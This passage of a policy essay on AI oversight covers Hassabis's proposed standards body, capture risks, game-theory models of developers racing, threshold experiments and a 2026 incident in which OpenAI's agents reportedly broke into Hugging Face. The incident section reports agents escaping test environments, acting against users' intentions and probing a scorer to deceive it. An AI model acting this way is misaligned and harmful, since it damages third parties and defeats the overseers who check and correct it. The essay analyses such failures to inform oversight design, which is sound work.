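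In June 2026 the American government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most capable models. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an alternative in his July essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

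He bases his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers and is supervised by a federal agency. The AI version would set benchmarks, and any model scoring above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class". Its developer would voluntarily submit the model up to 30 days before release. Staff would test whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it showed signs of deception. They would update the tests about every three months, and eventually write some that developers had never seen. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the developers.

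While testing is voluntary, a tester who thinks a model is dangerous can only warn its developer and the government. Once testing is compulsory, the same finding would keep the model off the market, so companies would have much stronger reasons to lobby over the thresholds and challenge the testers' methods. European officials can already restrict a model, but the experts there only advise them. Hassabis would have the same body test models and decide whether to restrict them.

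Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI all wanted outside testing before release and a single American-led system. Amodei would give a public agency, like the one that regulates aviation, the power to block a model. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* pointed out that China had no obvious reason to heed an American standards body. Hassabis would apply the rules to models from any country, which would give the body some hold over foreign companies that want American customers, but little over a Chinese model that anyone can download.

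### Who should pay

Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, because good testers are expensive and large-scale testing needs a lot of computing power. Congress gives the government's own testing centre $10 million a year, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends at least $84 million. An endowment could not easily fill the gap, since it would need $1.68 billion to produce $84 million a year at 5 percent. Industry funding is also arguably fair, because the companies creating the risk would pay for checking it.

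The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* asks whether a body funded by the developers could ever tell them to stop. Wallsten's example is the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded and largely paid for. It built a useful database of AI incidents, but he thinks it mostly produces guidance that all its members can accept. Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Altman and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had praised the plan. They may be willing to accept real limits, or they may not expect the body to impose any.

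Industry money is most dangerous when a company can stop paying. Brokers generally have to belong to FINRA to do business with the public, so they cannot punish it by leaving, but an AI developer could punish the body Hassabis proposes by leaving during its voluntary phase. Congress could prevent this by setting a compulsory fee from the start. Even then, an AI body might get most of its income from five or six companies, each of which would expect to be heard, while FINRA has thousands of member firms. A majority of independent board members would help only if someone other than the developers chose them, and Hassabis does not say who would.

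| | Members | Who appoints them | Access to company data | Annual budget | Output | Protection against capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' commission | Scientists under an intergovernmental body | Unsettled; perhaps states | Unsettled | Not given | Assessments, research agendas | Buffer between experts and governments |
| Morse and colleagues' UN panel | 40 states, 75 to 100 experts | Assembly, council and expert committee | Regular talks with an industry council | Not given | Annual report, half-yearly updates | Limits on members with industry ties |
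| Pouget and colleagues' risk report | Independent academics | Unsettled | Through intermediaries | Not given | Annual report | Academics control the text |
| Wallsten's institute | 14 residents, 20 to 30 visitors | Trustees and director | None | $11.62 million | Research, incident reports | Endowment that donors cannot take back |
| Hassabis's standards body | Technical staff, mostly independent board | Not stated | Models before release | Not given | Tests, later a pass or fail | Independent majority, federal oversight |

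None of these designs copies JASON, and no major proposal appears to call for an AI version of it. One reason may be that agencies can still order studies from JASON itself. JASON's secrecy would also hamper a group that had to convince the public or foreign governments. The part most worth copying is probably its contract, which lets several agencies buy short studies from the same small group.

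### Hiring people who know the industry

People who have recently trained a frontier model can often tell which test results to distrust. Morse and colleagues would bar current company employees and well-paid consultants from their expert committee, but not former employees. This is a sensible compromise with two weaknesses. Former employees' knowledge of the latest models quickly goes out of date. Many also leave with company shares, which the proposed definition of industry ties does not mention. A body could require members to sell these shares, but private company shares can be hard to sell, and some good candidates would refuse.

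Each working group of 15 or 20 people could include up to three with ties to industry or civil society. Because the groups would work by consensus, any one of these members could block a sentence in the text. Letting a large majority approve the text, with any dissent recorded, would remove this veto while still drawing on these members' knowledge.

An AI advisory body would need to do more than ask members to step aside when their own employer comes up. An employee of one developer may also gain from a harsh finding about a competitor, and has a stake in any standard that covers the whole industry. Recusing that person from every such matter would exclude them from most of the work. A better rule would let these members give evidence and answer questions, then have them leave before the others draft and vote, much as the ozone treaty's technology panel can require. Because the remaining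 members might misunderstand a technical point, the absent expert should be able to submit corrections of factual errors in the draft, which would be kept on record.

Wallsten budgets $200,000 to $300,000 for each senior scholar, including benefits, and admits that industry pays more. He is relying on independence and interesting colleagues to attract applicants anyway, which may work for economists and political scientists but less well for engineers. Paying his ten senior scholars $1 million each would add about $7.5 million a year, almost two-thirds of the whole budget. Short visits are cheaper, at $50,000 to $75,000 each, and let professors keep their posts. A developer could also lend staff and keep paying them, which would save the most money but also damage independence the most.

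Morse and colleagues suggest renewable two-year terms, which bring in people with recent knowledge. But members who want a second term have a reason not to annoy whoever decides on it. A single term of three or four years, with some members replaced each year, would remove that incentive, but the body would lose good people just as they had become most useful. Members might still go easy on a company they hoped to join next. A ban on working for developers for a year after their term would reduce this risk, but it would also deter younger researchers, who have most of their careers ahead of them.

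### Secrets and members from rival states

Security clearances would let members read intelligence about foreign AI programmes and classified tests of what models can do with weapons data, but not companies' files. Clearances take time to obtain, exclude most foreign citizens and restrict what members may publish. Secrecy would also make the body's influence hard to assess, as the Federation of American Scientists noted of JASON. One compromise is to clear a few members, who would write a secret annex and tell the others whether anything in it contradicted the public report, though the others could not check this themselves.

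Members from rival states would make a report harder for their governments to dismiss, and they could explain early which proposals those governments would reject. Pouget and colleagues consider China's involvement crucial because of its role in developing the most advanced systems. But developers and security agencies would share less with a panel that included scientists from a rival country, and some members might face pressure from their own governments. Morse and colleagues try to limit that pressure by excluding government employees from the expert committee. Read strictly, this would rule out professors at public universities in both California and China, so the rule would have to distinguish people who take orders from a ministry from those who only receive a state salary.

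A body cannot easily have both wide access to secrets and members from rival states. An international panel could judge the published evidence, while a group with security clearances in each country checked the panel's conclusions against what its own government knows. A group could tell the panel that a finding looked wrong but often could not say why, and the panel's scientists from rival states would have to decide whether to believe the group.

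## Whether expert advice could coordinate governments and AI companies

Even if every scientist on an expert body agreed that a type of model was dangerous, the companies building such models might still race ahead. The effect of the scientists' agreement would depend on what each company stands to gain by racing.

### Two games

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to slow down or race, without seeing the other's choice. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both slow and 2 if both race, while a developer that slows alone gets 0. A developer that races while its rival slows gets 3 in the first version of this game and 5 in the second.

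In the first game, let p be the probability that the rival slows. The expected value of slowing is 4p, and that of racing is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so slowing is better when p is above 2/3. If each developer thinks the other is 60 percent likely to slow, slowing is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by slowing. If a trusted finding raises each developer's estimate to 80 percent, slowing is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both slow.

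The finding has to be public to have this effect. A developer that received it in a private briefing would learn about the danger but wouldn't know whether its rival had too, so it might still expect the rival to race.

In the second game, if the rival slows with probability p, a developer can expect 2 + 3p from racing and 4p from slowing, so racing is better whatever the probability. Even a developer certain that its rival will slow gets 5 by racing and only 4 by slowing. Both developers would still race even if scientists convinced them that they would be better off slowing together.

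A penalty for racing would change this. If the penalty is between 1 and 2, the second game becomes like the first, and advice can again influence which outcome occurs. If it is more than 2, slowing is best whatever the rival does. Repeated play can also help. A developer that races once gains 1, but loses 2 in every later round if its rival races from then on. Slowing is then worthwhile if each round matters at least a third as much as the one before. This works only if each developer can see what the other did and neither expects to be able to win the whole contest in one round.

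Advice can also change what developers believe the payoffs are. A company may value racing at 5 because it expects to control whatever it builds. If scientists convince the company that it would probably lose control, it may lower that value to 3. The most useful finding might therefore be about the danger to the developer itself. Officials also have beliefs about the payoffs. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, has said that the risk of not being first is high, which seems to describe the second game.

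Even the first game gets harder with more players. Six companies signed the White House accord. Suppose slowing down benefits a company only if all the others slow down too. A company that thinks each of its five rivals is 90 percent likely to slow down, independently of the rest, should put the chance that all five will at only 59 percent.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

If officials asked how far AI development can go before it causes a catastrophe, scientists could probably give only a wide range. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg have used experimental games to study how such a range affects cooperation. They were interested in climate change but did not tell the players that.

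In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, played in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to ten chips costing 10 cents each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member 5 cents, but if the group's total fell below a threshold, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

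When players knew the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. All ten groups reached it when the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the average group contributed only 77 chips, and none avoided the loss. Players in those groups proposed higher targets than players who knew the threshold, but gave about half as much.

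Barrett and Dannenberg then worked out how much uncertainty about the threshold a group should be able to tolerate. An expensive chip costs its buyer 95 cents after the 5 cents it earns back. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range w chips wide, one more chip within that range reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1/w, which is worth €15/w. A selfish player should therefore buy it only if w is below about 15.8. They tested this with 300 more students in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) and compared the results with two versions of the earlier experiment.

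| Possible threshold | Average group contribution | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 154 | 4 of 10; the others had a 30 to 80% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 117 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 113 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 77 | None; one had a 7% chance | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed when the range widened from 10 chips to 20, as the calculation predicted. This is discouraging for scientists who can only narrow the range. Reducing it from 100 chips to 30 would be a considerable scientific achievement, but every group with a range of 30 still failed.

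By the same formula, players should tolerate a range of about 32 chips if the loss were €30, and about 33 if expensive chips cost half as much. Engineers who make safety measures cheaper might therefore help cooperation as much as scientists who locate the danger more precisely. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test either change.

In practice, a new finding would arrive after companies had already made some decisions. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, simulated this with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and contributed toward a group threshold over ten rounds. A group that missed the threshold lost 90 percent of its remaining money. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90 percent chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42 percent for groups told only that it lay between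 $0 and $240.

Some groups received a surprise warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to $84–$156 did not help, and those groups had a 38 percent chance of being safe. Narrowing it to $108–$132 raised the chance to 61 percent, but with only ten groups in each version, this improvement could be luck. The average group with the narrower range contributed $124, and less than $2 more from each player would have made it completely safe.

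A warning can also reveal that the danger is closer than people thought. In a larger experiment, Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, first told some groups to expect a threshold of around 100 tokens, then told them halfway through that it was around 150. The players responded by contributing more, but only 36 percent of the groups that got the more precise warning reached 150, compared with 28 percent of groups that had faced an uncertain threshold around 150 from the start. Even among groups that had known from the start that the threshold was exactly 150, only 64 percent reached it, which suggests that certainty helps less when avoiding the danger requires larger contributions.

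Players' first pledges predicted their eventual contributions poorly, but pledges made halfway through predicted them better. After an important finding, an expert body could therefore ask developers to renew their commitments instead of relying on old ones.

These experiments were games played for small sums by equal players who accepted the range they were given. AI developers are unequal, deal with one another for years and do not agree that a threshold exists. Wide uncertainty harmed cooperation less in Hurlstone and colleagues' ten-round game of 2025 than in Barrett and Dannenberg's single round, so lasting relationships may help. The exact numbers would not carry over to AI, but the experiments suggest that a wide range of estimates for where danger begins would restrain few developers. Bengio and colleagues' range for AI progress by 2030 runs from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration.

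Governments could instead choose an artificial threshold, such as a score on a test of whether a model helps a novice make a weapon. Everyone would know where it was, but crossing it would not automatically cause a disaster, so fear of the disaster would be a weaker deterrent. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when the real threshold is known, "nature herself enforces an agreement". Governments would have to impose the penalties for crossing an artificial threshold themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend measures like the ozone treaty's trade restrictions for cases where the threshold is too uncertain to deter anyone.

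### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a useful test of what a standing expert body could do. Suppose one had existed that could ask questions and publish the answers but had no legal powers.

An expert body would have had reason to question AI companies well before July. METR had reviewed four companies, including OpenAI, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says METR's report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping from test environments. An expert body could have asked each company how it monitored its agents during tests, but it could not have ordered improvements.

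Testing models shortly before release, as Demis Hassabis proposes, would probably have missed the model mainly responsible, an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. METR's *June 2026 progress report* argues that periodic reviews of a whole company are more promising for this kind of risk than assessments of single models at release.

According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week later. An expert body that depended on company reports would have heard nothing about the attack while it was under way.

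Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and told law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI, as a customer, then asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected. An internal alert on 19 July prompted OpenAI to investigate. The next day, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

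On 16 July, an expert body could have sent Hugging Face's evidence in confidence to every company that was testing agents' hacking skills and asked each to check its records. This might have identified the source of the attack up to four days sooner. The delay did limited harm because Hugging Face had already contained the attack, but a four-day delay could matter a great deal if agents were still inside a hospital's systems. The body could not have forced companies to search their records, and a company that suspected its own agents might have been slow to reply.

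Outsiders then waited weeks for a full explanation. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. Forlini (2026) complained in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face had published a detailed account by 29 July, while OpenAI had offered seven bullet points. Hugging Face later had to correct some details, including how long the attack had lasted, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. An expert body could have published a short weekly statement of the known facts, with the doubtful ones marked, but it could not have made OpenAI contribute.

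OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, would examine how the models had behaved. The investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report and 44 days after the attack's peak ended.

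Wijk and colleagues changed the public account of what the agents were after. OpenAI had said in its July statement that they were after the solutions to a test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce acceptable answers and were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Hiding the solutions better would therefore not have removed their main motive.

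The investigators could work only on OpenAI's terms, since OpenAI had asked for the review and limited the period it covered. METR thinks investigators of a serious incident should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and analyse training data. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the prototype, so outsiders would have needed its help to run it. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report also left out the exact instructions it had given the agents.

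An expert body could have agreed on terms of access with every developer in advance, which would have saved time and stopped a company from choosing its investigators after an accident. But it could not have held OpenAI to those terms without legal powers. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the forum version of the report, praised the investigators but objected to OpenAI's restrictions. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes, and suggested making such access compulsory for severe incidents.

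The NTSB is a good model because it can demand evidence but can only recommend changes to safety rules. An AI body could have the same legal right to investigate and remain advisory. That right would probably have helped most in July.

The newsletter post *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* calls for a body with legal authority to inspect AI companies. It claims that the United States built an independent nuclear regulator without waiting for a reactor to melt down, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in 1975, nine years after a partial meltdown at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan. The agency it replaced had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The proposal may still be sound, but this history suggests that governments often act only after an accident.

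### Contacts between rivals

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring Chinese and Western scientists together in private, much as the Pugwash conferences did with scientists from the Cold War blocs. They began in England in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao signed a statement of "red lines" for AI systems. The red lines include copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and autonomously carrying out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.

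These red lines are artificial thresholds that governments could adopt, but they are not exact. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, which fits part of the description of one red line. Whether they did enough harm to cross it is debatable, and nobody has the job of deciding. A joint panel of American and Chinese scientists could write tests for each red line and judge incidents against them, but their governments would still have to set the consequences.

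The United States and China also have an official channel. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that on 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents. Officials planned to hold the next exchange by November. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

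An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack. But officials can pass on only what they know, and in July OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents were responsible. If the target had been a Chinese company, American officials might have denied involvement in good faith and later had to admit they were wrong. Scientists from both countries could agree beforehand on what evidence would show that an agent had acted without orders, and which records developers should keep to provide it. They could do this without settling whether either country should slow down.

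Some company leaders have called for slower AI development. Dario Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the first step and that Altman promised OpenAI would match it. But Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

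Meta has delayed a model over its own safety and security concerns. This suggests that slowing down without its competitors is not always the worst outcome for a company, especially when a faulty model would damage its business.

The leaders' statements resemble the students' pledges, which nearly everyone kept when it was in their interest and most people broke when it was not. The promise of embedded evaluators is more useful than general support for slowing down, because evaluators could eventually tell one company what another was doing, provided they were free to report it. Competitors that agree to delay their products may break competition law, so governments might have to authorise the agreement.

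### Objections and replies

Developers could capture an expert body without paying it. METR's investigators took no money from OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, but they needed the company's permission to do their work. Investigators who hope to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. Publishing the terms of access helps, and Wijk and colleagues did so. They also stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. A legal right to investigate would reduce the pressure much more.

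The threshold experiments suggest a risk of false consensus. If cooperation collapses when scientists give a wide range for the threshold, they may be tempted to give a narrower one than they believe. Something similar happened with climate change in 2009, when governments endorsed a limit of 2°C as "the scientific view", although scientists disagreed about where the danger began. A year later negotiators were discussing 1.5°C. An AI panel should publish its members' separate estimates and leave governments to choose a limit openly as a matter of policy. The limit might then carry less authority, but a new study would be less likely to discredit the scientists.

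Keeping the advice secret would defeat much of its purpose, because a report seen by only one government cannot change what rival developers expect of each other. An advisory body could publish its conclusion and keep the supporting evidence confidential, but rivals would have little reason to believe the conclusion unless some of the body's scientists came from countries or companies they trust.

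Publication could also leak dangerous knowledge. A report explaining exactly how a model helped with a weapon could teach someone to make one, and a company's files could help its competitors. The August reports suggest that a body can publish a good deal safely, because the agents' motives, the dates and the failures of monitoring are useful to the public even without instructions for an attack. Biology is harder, since even saying which approach worked may help an attacker. For such findings, a body could publish only whether a model passed a test, and give the details to the few people who need them to fix the problem. Some results will be too dangerous to share with a rival state at all, and coordination on those will have to rest on weaker evidence.

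Critics could fairly object that nobody elected these experts. The experts only give advice, but if every developer expects the others to follow a panel's recommendation, the panel has in effect made the decision. Where to draw a line also affects who makes money and who bears the risk, and scientists have no special right to decide that. The panel could instead act as what Pielke calls an honest broker and give elected officials several possible lines, with the likely drawbacks of each, though different governments might then choose different lines.

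A government or company can also use an inquiry as an excuse for delay. Two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about it, saying the company was still investigating. That was reasonable so soon afterwards, but a company could give the same answer for months. Fixed deadlines for preliminary findings would help. Requiring the riskiest work to stop until the findings were ready would help more, because the company would then have its own reason to want them quickly. A pause over a false alarm could cost the company a great deal, so the pause should expire unless officials renew it.

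Governments and AI companies can also ignore expert advice. METR's report on escaping agents came out in May, less than two months before the attack. OpenAI may have been responding to it with changes that it had not yet finished, but the company has admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Congress could require developers to answer such a report in writing within 30 days, much as federal agencies must respond to the Government Accountability Office. An answer would not have stopped the agents, but OpenAI would have had to state before the attack how it was monitoring them.
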